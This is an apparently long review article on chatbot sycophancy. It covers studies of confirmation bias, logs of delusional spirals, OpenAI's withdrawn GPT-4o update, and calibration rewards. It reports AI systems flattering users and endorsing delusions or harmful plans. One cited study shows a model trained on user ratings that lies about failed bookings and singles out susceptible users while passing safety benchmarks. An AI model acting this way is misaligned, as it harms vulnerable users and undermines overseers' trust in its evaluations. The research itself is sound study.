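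To test this on people, the researchers recruited 557 participants for a version of a puzzle from 1960. Everyone saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated how likely their guess was to be right. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but 2-4-6 also suggests narrower rules, such as "goes up by 2".

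| How the chatbot chose sequences | Example after the guess "goes up by 2" | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To fit the guess | 8-10-12 | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | – | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To break the guess | 2-8-14 | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a list of random even numbers | unrelated to the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The chatbot that confirmed guesses had instructions to give only sequences that obeyed the true rule, so it was close to the selective chatbot in the simulations. People who used it became more confident and rarely found the rule. The ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions on choosing sequences, had much the same effect. People who saw random sequences did far better, although about 70% of them still missed the rule. Most of the benefit was that they stopped believing their wrong guesses.

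In a fifth condition, the chatbot had instructions to praise participants' thinking but none about sequences. 11.8% of these participants found the rule, so the praise did no obvious extra harm. This suggests that the choice of examples matters more here than a flattering tone.

Confirming and disconfirming sequences clearly had different effects on confidence, but the difference in discovery (8.4% against 14.1%) could be due to chance. In the group with random sequences, 16.1% of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, which may have distorted the comparison. The task took about five minutes, and participants had no personal stake in the rule, which concerned even numbers. Batista and Griffiths note that people may be harder to sway on political or social questions, or may be easier to sway if chatbots take more care not to offend on those topics.

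The experiment also does not show why the ordinary chatbot behaved as it did. Training on approval is one possible cause. Another is that the chatbot interpreted each guess as a request for examples that fit it.

### How far the model resembles a real conversation

The simulated user has no source of information except the chatbot. Suppose she is convinced of the falsehood and the chatbot always selects facts that agree with her. About 64 of every 100 reports will favour the falsehood and 36 the truth, a net gain of 28 for the falsehood. Of every 100 impartial facts from other sources, 40 favour the falsehood and 60 the truth, a net gain of 20 for the truth. She would therefore need about 1.4 outside facts per chatbot report to cancel the drift. On these numbers, someone who also reads newspapers and talks to friends is much safer than someone who spends all day with a chatbot.

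In other ways the model may understate the danger. A real user who is 60% sure of something does not usually argue the opposite 40% of the time, as the simulated user does. If she always voiced the view she thought more likely, her chance of becoming 99% sure of the falsehood, if she starts at 50% sure, would rise from 15% to about 27%. She also treats every report as independent evidence, which is correct in the model but often wrong in life. Twelve articles about the same study amount to one piece of evidence, and a reader who counts them as twelve will be far too confident.

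The yes-or-no question is another simplification, as The Decoder points out. A question about vaccine safety has in-between answers, and a long conversation can produce theories that neither the user nor the chatbot started with. The 50% starting point suits a disputed question better than an outlandish belief, which most people would initially consider almost certainly false. Selection alone would hardly ever lead them to believe it, so something else would have to make the idea plausible first. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) adds users' biases and their liking for flattery to this kind of model, and finds that opinion can then switch between two stable states, one of them delusional.

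It is also unclear which sycophancy rate to use. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50–70%, based on SycEval, the benchmark of answers under pressure. According to Batista and Griffiths, that study found that chatbots behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%. The choice matters because 58.2% is above both tipping thresholds (42% for selection and 17% for fabrication), while 14.7% is below both. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot selects facts to please the user.

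### What documented cases show about cause

PPC Land reports that the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots, has documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling. In one widely reported case, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. According to The Decoder, he noticed the chatbot was flattering him, but this didn't protect him.

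Such cases show that the pattern occurs and that awareness does not always prevent it, but not how common it is or what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot. People have had delusions about radio and television for decades, and few psychiatrists would conclude that the broadcasts caused them.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. Most of the messages came from conversations with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. An AI labelled the messages, and agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time on a sample. It marked more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, 37.5% as attributing grand significance to the user or their ideas, and 21.2% as presenting the chatbot as sentient.

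The 70% figure is hard to interpret because the researchers' definition of sycophancy includes summarising what the user has said, which a good listener also does. The study also has no comparison group. Many participants came from a support group, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, so they can't tell whether the chatbots were more sycophantic in these conversations than in ordinary ones that ended well.

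Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 such users to ask who was influencing whom. Their statistical model uses earlier messages from both sides to predict whether the next message will endorse a delusion, with each message's influence fading over time. The model fitted the logs much better when the chatbot's messages could influence the user's than when influence ran only from user to chatbot.

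A delusional message from a user had a strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect lost half its strength in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and lasted nearly twice as long. The largest influence overall came from the chatbot's own earlier messages, which on average roughly tripled the odds that it would later endorse a delusion. The chatbot in the simulations responds only to the user's latest statement, whereas a real chatbot may keep a delusion going even after the user has begun to doubt it.

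Better prediction does not prove causation, as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge. Something outside the logs could influence both the user's messages and the chatbot's. If a user has stopped sleeping and becomes more deluded over several days, the chatbot's messages may reflect this early on and so predict the user's later messages without causing them. A user's vulnerability and a chatbot's influence can also work together. Moore told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that enthusiastic chatbots can destabilise someone who is "primed for delusion".

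*DelusionEval* (2026) tests newer chatbots on transcripts from 18 users and compares their behaviour with the original replies. It reports that current chatbots still show behaviours typical of delusional spirals. Because the users' messages are fixed, the test can compare different chatbots on the same conversation, but it can't show whether a different reply would have changed anyone's mind.

An experiment that made chatbots encourage delusions would be unethical. A company could instead give randomly chosen users a less agreeable version and compare how often signs of delusion appear in each group. Outside researchers cannot run that comparison without the companies' help. Moore and colleagues have called on companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with researchers.

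## Why users and companies may keep rewarding agreement

Companies already test new chatbot versions on small groups of users, but mainly to find out which version people like. Before OpenAI releases an updated ChatGPT model to everyone, it gives the model to a small group and compares their ratings and usage with those of people using the old version. In April 2025 a model did well in this test, but OpenAI withdrew it days after release because it flattered people.

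The claim that models will converge on agreement can mean two things, both of which depend on people preferring agreement. The first is drift, in which a company trains a model on its own users' feedback and the model agrees with them more and more. This could happen even if the company had no competitors. The second is market convergence, in which people stay with chatbots that agree with them, so companies copy those chatbots and rival products become more alike. This could happen without any training on ratings, because companies can see which products keep their customers.

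### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. This rate is the share of approving replies among those that clearly approved or disapproved. The ranges below come from the results for each model in the paper's 2025 preprint, which has the same title.

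| Prompts | People who approved | Models, average | Models, range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | 87% | 77–94% |
| 2,000 conflicts in which Reddit readers blamed the person asking | 0% | 51% | – |
| 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions | – | 47% | 22–71% |

The harmful actions included forging a former supervisor's signature on a document for a university.

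The paper's headline figure, which the press repeated, is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This is a difference in percentage points. For personal advice, the gap between 87% and 39% is 48 points, reported in the paper as "48% higher". As a ratio, the models approved 2.2 times as often as people, or about 120% more often. No ratio can be calculated for the Reddit conflicts because the human rate is zero. The 49 matches the average of the figures for the three sets of prompts, which are 48, 51 and 47.

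The human standard is also fairly strict, because the advice came from professional columnists and the Reddit comments that readers liked best. A friend would probably be gentler. In the Reddit conflicts, human approval is zero because the sample includes only posts where readers had blamed the poster. A model that answered at random would approve of half of them. The models' 51% approval rate therefore shows that they often miss faults that readers see. To show that they favour the user, we would also need to know how often they approve when readers side with the poster.

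### What approval does to people, and whether they come back for it

Cheng and colleagues then ran three pre-registered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict taken from Reddit and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either reasonable or unreasonable.

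The table shows how much approval changed people's answers on a seven-point scale, compared with disapproval:

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, tone of the reply varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, supposed author varied | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller but still clear when people discussed their own lives. Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

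People rated the quality of the approving replies 9–15% higher and trusted the chatbot somewhat more. After the live chat, people who had received approval were more likely to say they would use the chatbot again for similar questions, by about 0.6 points out of seven. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI than when told a person wrote it, but approval influenced their judgment just as much either way.

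This supports the idea that agreement wins customers, but less than it seems to. The less agreeable chatbot in the live chat had instructions to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may well prefer approval to condemnation without preferring it to a balanced answer, such as "I can see why you were hurt, but your sister had a point." The study has no balanced condition, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. Naveed and Fain did include an ordinary chatbot, and people did not rate the flattering version above it. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues also measured participants' intentions after a single conversation, and many people who say they will return to a product never do.

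More worryingly, few people seemed to notice that the chatbot was taking their side. In the preprint's analysis of participants' written comments on the live chats, 7% of those who had talked to the approving chatbot described it as objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% for the disapproving one. Some described an approving chatbot's guidance as "free from bias", and customers who think a chatbot is fair won't penalise it for taking their side.

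### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case of a released product becoming more sycophantic is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published days after the release, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes the finished model. In this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together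 they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose that the combined reward for correcting a user is 0.5 points higher than for agreeing, and that three changes each reduce this lead by 0.2. Any one of them leaves correction ahead by 0.3, and any two leave it ahead by 0.1. With all three, agreement leads by 0.1, and training starts to push the model towards agreeing.

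OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users in the small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company had to choose between these doubts and the positive results from users, and released the model.

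The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI saw from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The withdrawn model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the model called people "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine".

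It is hard to say how much of this came from the thumbs-up data. OpenAI described user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift, but it had changed several things together and published no results with only one of them removed. The episode is still good evidence that a company can accidentally make its model more agreeable by following its users' ratings. It also shows that users can force a reversal, at least when a model becomes so flattering over a weekend that people start to joke and complain about it. If the same change had come in ten small steps, users might not have noticed.

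OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when user trials look good.

### Training on user feedback alone

OpenAI mixed its users' ratings with other rewards. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns when trained only on users' ratings. Such training is attractive to companies because the ratings are free and come from the people the product is for.

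The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. It talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who gave each conversation a positive or negative rating. An algorithm called Kahneman–Tversky optimisation then made well-rated kinds of reply more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the cycle repeated. (Unlike ordinary RLHF, this method needs no pairs of replies to compare, so it suits thumbs-up data.) There were four settings:

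| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talking to a "therapist" about a temptation, such as drugs | Support for giving in | To encourage the harmful behaviour |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | To say that a failed booking had succeeded |
| Asking whether to try something risky | The user doing it and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
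| Asking about politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared after only a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Many real users who confide in a therapist want sound advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population in which most users rewarded good advice and a few rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background information. It encouraged their harmful plans and treated everyone else properly.

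This happens because a model can get good ratings from both groups only by telling them apart. If it gives everyone good advice, it loses the approval of the 2%, and if it encourages everyone, it loses the approval of the 98%. In RLHF with paid raters, the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its reply, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average. A user's messages, and any stored memory of earlier ones, give it much more information about that user.

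This makes the problem hard to find with the usual checks. If 2% of the 10,000 users in a trial were susceptible, those 200 would get dangerous encouragement and rate it highly, while the other 9,800 would see a well-behaved assistant. Satisfaction would go up, and few people would have reason to complain. On standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as it had before training.

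The researchers' attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. They added ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the training mix, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of their trips.

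The study used simulated users, who may be easier to tell apart than real people. The descriptions of susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, although the researchers report that the results did not rely on this. Except in the attempted fixes, the training included no reward for accuracy or safety. The study is therefore a better guide to the behaviour that user ratings reward than to the behaviour a company would get by combining many training signals.

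### Training a model to be warm

A chatbot can also drift towards agreement without ratings, if a company decides to make it friendlier. OpenAI's withdrawn update was partly an attempt to improve ChatGPT's default personality. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) studied the effect of making models friendlier on its own in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

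They took real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer while trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models to imitate them. The models ranged from Llama-8b to GPT-4o. According to Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, 3,667 pairs of messages were enough. The researchers then asked the original and the warm models questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm models made more errors in every condition:

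| What the user wrote | Extra errors by the warm models |
| --- | --- |
| The question alone | 7.4 percentage points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong answer the user believed | 11 |
| The question, a wrong answer and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and says that they think it is. The original model says that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees that it is flat. (The paper's abstract speaks of error rates 10 to 30 points higher, which is well above the 7.4-point average for plain questions.)

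Several checks suggest that warmth caused the extra errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations but with curt, neutral replies, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models'. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length hardly changed the result. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one scored lower on general knowledge. They generally retained the facts but were less likely to state them in a friendly conversation.

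One weakness of the experiment is that its definition of warmth included validating language, along with sympathy and an informal style. Training a model to validate people may directly teach it to agree with them, so the experiment doesn't show whether kindness without validation would reduce accuracy as much. The preprint also reports that instructing two of the models to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects than training them. A developer may therefore be able to get a friendly tone with less loss of accuracy by instructing a model instead of training it.

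Warmth seems to cause harm by changing what the model says. In Cheng and colleagues' study of imagined conflicts, giving replies a friendly, human tone instead of a neutral one, without changing their content, made no significant difference to how people judged the conflict. Companies that all try to build friendly assistants could therefore end up with similarly sycophantic ones, even if none wants sycophancy or copies it from a rival.

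### Competing for an audience

El and Zou come closest to an experiment on competition itself. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write pairs of messages about the same product, election candidate or news story. Another model played 20 people with different personalities, who commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the two small models on the message most of the simulated people chose. In one version of the training, the models also learned to predict the comments.

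The gains were modest. The "6.3% increase in sales" means that the trained Llama beat its untrained version in about 56% of head-to-head comparisons instead of 50%. Real people gave a similar result, choosing the trained model's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons. Most of the harms were also uncommon, which makes some of the percentage increases sound larger than they are. These are the rates before and after the version of the training that included comments, as labelled by GPT-4o:

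| Share of messages with | Qwen | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False claims about a product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in an election message | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in an election message | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in a social-media post | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in a post | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

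Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, which is the "188.6%" in the paper's abstract, but Llama's fell. The abstract also pairs Llama's 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in false product claims from a different training run. Training on choices alone produced the 6.3% gain and raised false claims by 5.7%. Training with comments produced the 14.0% rise and a slightly smaller gain in sales.

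Nine out of ten comparisons still showed more harmful content after training, so competing for approval seems to erode accuracy somewhat. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether rival products become alike. The gap between Qwen and Llama narrowed on three of the measures in the table and widened on the two that concern elections. During training, each model's messages competed only with other messages from the same model. The simulated customers also chose once and never found out whether a product worked, so a misleading message could not lose the model any future business.

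In real markets, the person who chooses the product may not be the one its faults harm. El and Zou point out that the harm from deceptive messages usually falls on the public, while the company pays only if a court holds it liable. Sycophantic advice can also harm people other than the customer. If a chatbot persuades someone that they owe their sister no apology, the sister bears part of the harm.

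### What pushes companies the other way

The complaints about GPT-4o show that some users dislike flattery, and a company whose product is widely mocked has a reason to fix it quickly. This pressure works best against obvious flattery. Someone who would be embarrassed to be called divine may still enjoy hearing that they were right to be angry, particularly if they think the chatbot is neutral.

Companies have a stronger reason to build assistants that correct people when those people use them for work. A programmer whose assistant approves a faulty plan will often see the program fail, and an accountant whose assistant accepts a wrong total may hear about it from a client. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts less pandering when users can compare advice with results in this way. The employer also often chooses and pays for the tool, and gains nothing when it flatters the staff. These checks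 can still fail or come late. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, programmers accepted more faulty code from the model after it was trained with RLHF, although they could run the code. None of these studies followed paying customers, so we also don't know how much business companies lose because of sycophantic errors.

Another counterweight is that developers now do much of their training on tasks with checkable answers. A model rewarded for solving equations correctly gains nothing by agreeing with a user's wrong solution. But this effect does not necessarily carry over to other conversations. The warm models trained by Ibrahim and colleagues kept their scores in mathematics while becoming more likely to endorse false beliefs. In the open models that Yang and colleagues followed, the largest rise in agreement after supervised fine-tuning came during training on checkable answers. A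 company could therefore sell a model that is excellent at work tasks but still tells people what they want to hear about personal matters, such as their marriages.

Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market alone will fix sycophancy, and suggest that regulators require companies to test models for it before release. That seems reasonable for personal advice, where users rarely learn that the advice was bad. The market is more likely to fix it in coding and other work where users can see the results.

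### Have products become alike?

Even a clear preference for agreement doesn't necessarily make products similar. Suppose that each month 10% of a frank chatbot's users switch to an agreeable rival, and 8% of the rival's users switch back. The user shares stabilise when the two flows are equal, which happens when the agreeable chatbot has 10/18, or about 56%, of the users. The frank one keeps the other 44%, perhaps because some people want frankness. The products become alike only if the frank chatbot's owner imitates the rival to win back users.

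A company can also offer different behaviour to different people. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would let users choose between several default personalities. This could keep a frank option available, but it could also let people who want constant approval choose a personality that provides it.

The best evidence on actual products is the comparison of 11 models tested between March and August 2025. On ordinary advice, every model leaned towards the user, approving at least 77% of the time when it took a clear position. Approval of harmful actions varied widely, from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3.

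Many replies took no clear position, and leaving them out can give a misleading picture. The counts in the preprint also let us work out how often each model clearly approved as a share of all its replies:

| Model | Advice: of clear positions | Advice: of all replies | Harmful actions: of clear positions | Harmful actions: of all replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 91% | 19% | 67% | 15% |
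| GPT-5 | 91% | 39% | 57% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 79% | 18% | 29% | 8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80% | 28% | 25% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 40% | 71% | 17% |
| People | 39% | 12% | – | – |

Judged only by its clear positions, GPT-5 looks about twice as willing as Claude to approve of harmful actions. As a share of all replies, it approved of them less often than Claude did, because it hardly ever took a position on them. (The figures for all replies are rougher, since the raters who checked the labels often disagreed about replies that approved only by implication.)

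The two OpenAI models also come from before and after the April 2025 update. GPT-5 openly approved of ordinary users about twice as often as the older model, and of harmful actions less than a third as often. OpenAI seems to have become stricter about dangerous requests and more encouraging about everything else, rather than simply drifting towards agreement, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

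The models' shared tendency to approve when giving ordinary advice also does not show that competition caused it. Even Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download and run for free, approved 77% of the time. Developers also train on similar text and on answers written by one another's models, which could give their models the same habits whether or not users reward them.

All 11 models are now out of date, but the tendency to agree seems to have persisted. The uninstructed GPT-5.4-mini in Naveed and Fain's study still agreed with users' stated views most of the time on one benchmark. That doesn't show that companies' models are converging. If the market were making them converge, the average rate of agreement should rise across companies and the differences between them should shrink. To test this, researchers would have to give the same prompts to several companies' models, release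 after release. They would also need to compare consumer chatbots with products sold mainly to businesses, where competition for users' affection should matter less. The 2025 comparison covers a single period, so it can't show whether the models were growing more alike, and they still differed widely on harmful actions.

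## Methods for tying confidence and agreement to truth

When users can't tell whether advice was right, competition gives companies little reason to prevent confident errors or false agreement. A developer who wants to prevent them can change what training rewards, what instructions the model gets, or what appears next to its answers. The methods with the strongest guarantees require someone to know which answers are true.

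### Rewards for honest confidence

A scoring rule grades a model's stated confidence by whether its answer was right. The rule is proper if the model gets its best average score by stating its true chance of being right.

The Brier score is proper. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence q, the average squared gap is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

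Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. A model with a 70% chance of being right therefore receives an average penalty of 0.21 if it states 70%, 0.25 if it states 50% and 0.30 if it states 100%. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between confidence and outcome, the average penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

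A proper rule doesn't by itself make a model accurate. A model that trains only on the Brier score can give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence and lose nothing. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns that training on such rules alone may improve calibration at the expense of accuracy. Damani and colleagues avoid this by adding a point for a right answer. With Z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, their reward is

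Z − (q − Z)².

If the model states its true probability p of being right, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence scores 0, while a guess with a 30% chance of being right, stated with 30% confidence, scores 0.09 on average.

This doesn't work with every proper rule. With the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, the same guess would get about −0.31, and a deliberate error would do better whenever the model's best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. The logarithmic score puts no limit on the penalty for a confident error. Damani and colleagues prove that their result holds for any proper rule with bounded scores, as long as correctness carries enough weight.

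They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, and tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The 20,000 training questions each required facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had too little to go on. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets, including trivia, mathematics and science:

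| Training | Accuracy, familiar | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only on correctness had a calibration error of 0.37, equal to its error rate, which suggests that it stated nearly 100% confidence in everything. RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on familiar questions, while lowering accuracy by about one point. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since merely asking the correctness-only model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

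On unfamiliar questions, RLCR's error was still 0.21. The model also sometimes gave several incompatible answers to the same question, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

### Models that rarely try low confidence

Later methods build on the same reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) combines it with confidence that the model states during its reasoning as well as in its final answer. But *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that the three models it examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. A better reward alone may not solve this problem, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model tries.

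Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a hard question correctly. It states 90% confidence in 98 of 100 attempts and 30% in the other two. The Brier reward is clearly higher for 30%, but training pushes the model towards a given value in proportion to how often the model tries it. Here the push towards 30% is about 13 times weaker than if the model tried the two values equally often.

After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's confidence still did not fully reflect the difficulty of the problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

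The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and its success rate on that question is used to set a target confidence for each answer. The target is the average of the success rate and 1 if the answer was right, or 0 if it was wrong. If the model solves a question 30% of the time, its right answers get a target of 65% and its wrong ones 15%, so the average over all its answers is still 30%. The researchers then select equal numbers of examples for each target, so the model practises stating the whole range of confidence levels. They use wrong answers to teach it to state low confidence, but train its reasoning only on right answers.

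| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, general questions | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released model | 59% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 45% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 65% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 44% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 46% | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The first round also improved calibration and AUROC for four other training methods. The round still helped when the model expressed its confidence as "low", "medium" or "high" instead of a percentage, which is closer to how assistants normally write. However, training used only mathematics problems, and none of the five methods got the error on general questions below 0.17. Users should still expect overconfidence on topics outside the training.

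### When the label is a rater's opinion

All these results depend on a program that checks answers against the correct ones. If a developer uses the same reward but lets raters decide which answers count as right, the mathematics stays the same, except that p becomes the probability that a rater approves the answer. The model then earns the most reward by giving the answer raters are most likely to approve and stating the probability of approval as its confidence.

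If raters approve 80% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones (about the rate at which readers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues accepted errors after RLHF), an answer with a 30% chance of being right has a 69.5% chance of approval (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.65). The training therefore rewards the model for stating about 70% confidence. The model gets the most reward by stating 65% confidence in an answer that is certainly wrong and only 80% in one that is certainly right. The training can also favour a persuasive error over an awkwardly argued truth, since an error that 65% of raters approve gets an average reward of 0.42, while a truth that 50% approve gets 0.25.

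Could the developer correct for this? If experts check a sample of answers, they can estimate how often raters approve right answers (a) and wrong ones (b). An approval probability u then corresponds to a real probability of

(u − b) / (a − b).

But b, the rate at which raters approve wrong answers, can change during training. In the task-specific version of the reading experiment, it rose from 41% to 65%. A developer who kept using 41% would convert the 69.5% approval rate into 73% confidence, when the correct figure is 30%. Experts would therefore have to keep checking answers throughout training. If raters approved right and wrong answers equally often, no correction would be possible.

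### Matching wording to the model's own confidence

Instead of tying confidence to truth, a developer can try to make a model's wording reflect its internal confidence. This needs no answer key, and instructions alone can achieve some of it. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, estimated a model's internal confidence in a claim by generating 20 further answers and checking how many supported it. Another model rated how decisive the claim sounded, from 0 to 1. The faithfulness of a reply is

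1 − average |decisiveness − internal confidence|.

If a reply states one claim flatly (1.0) with an internal confidence of 0.9 and hedges another (0.4) with an internal confidence of 0.6, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2. The reply scores 0.85, which is 1 minus the average gap. The score for a whole test weights every level of internal confidence equally, so a model that states everything flatly gets about 0.5.

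Without special instructions, 16 models had average scores between 0.36 and 0.54. Simple requests to express uncertainty raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62, even when the researchers picked the best request for each test. The MetaFaith method has a language model write a more elaborate instruction, which describes the assistant as keenly aware of what it does and doesn't know and gives examples of uncertain language. On a set of factual questions, this raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.53 to about 0.73, and accuracy across the tests stayed much the same. Human judges preferred these answers to ones produced with a simple request 83% of the time.

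When Liu and colleagues removed the description of self-awareness and kept the advice on hedging, the four models they tested retained between about half and four fifths of the improvement. This suggests that the description plays a smaller role than they claim when they call it crucial.

A model can also score well on faithfulness without varying its hedges. If it gave every claim the same middling hedge, with a decisiveness of 0.5, it would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75, as high as GPT-4o-mini did with MetaFaith. The judges' preference suggests that MetaFaith's hedges are more useful than a uniform hedge, but the faithfulness score alone can't show this.

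Even perfectly faithful wording can mislead, because a model that consistently repeats a misconception would do so without hedging. For most models tested, faithfulness was only weakly or moderately related to calibration against accuracy, so developers need to measure both. The models in the study are now old, and all the tests were in English.

### Confidence labels and sources in the interface

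A company can also display a confidence label or sources beside an answer without changing the answer itself. *When Should I Trust This?* examines how people use these, through interviews and a large experiment. The eight interviewees all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but disagreed about what "85% confident" meant. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

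In the experiment, 5,151 American users of AI each saw a screenshot of one exchange, about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong. One advised watering the snake plant every day, and another gave five times the correct starting dose. Some participants saw no indicator, while others saw source icons or one of several indicators of high or low confidence.

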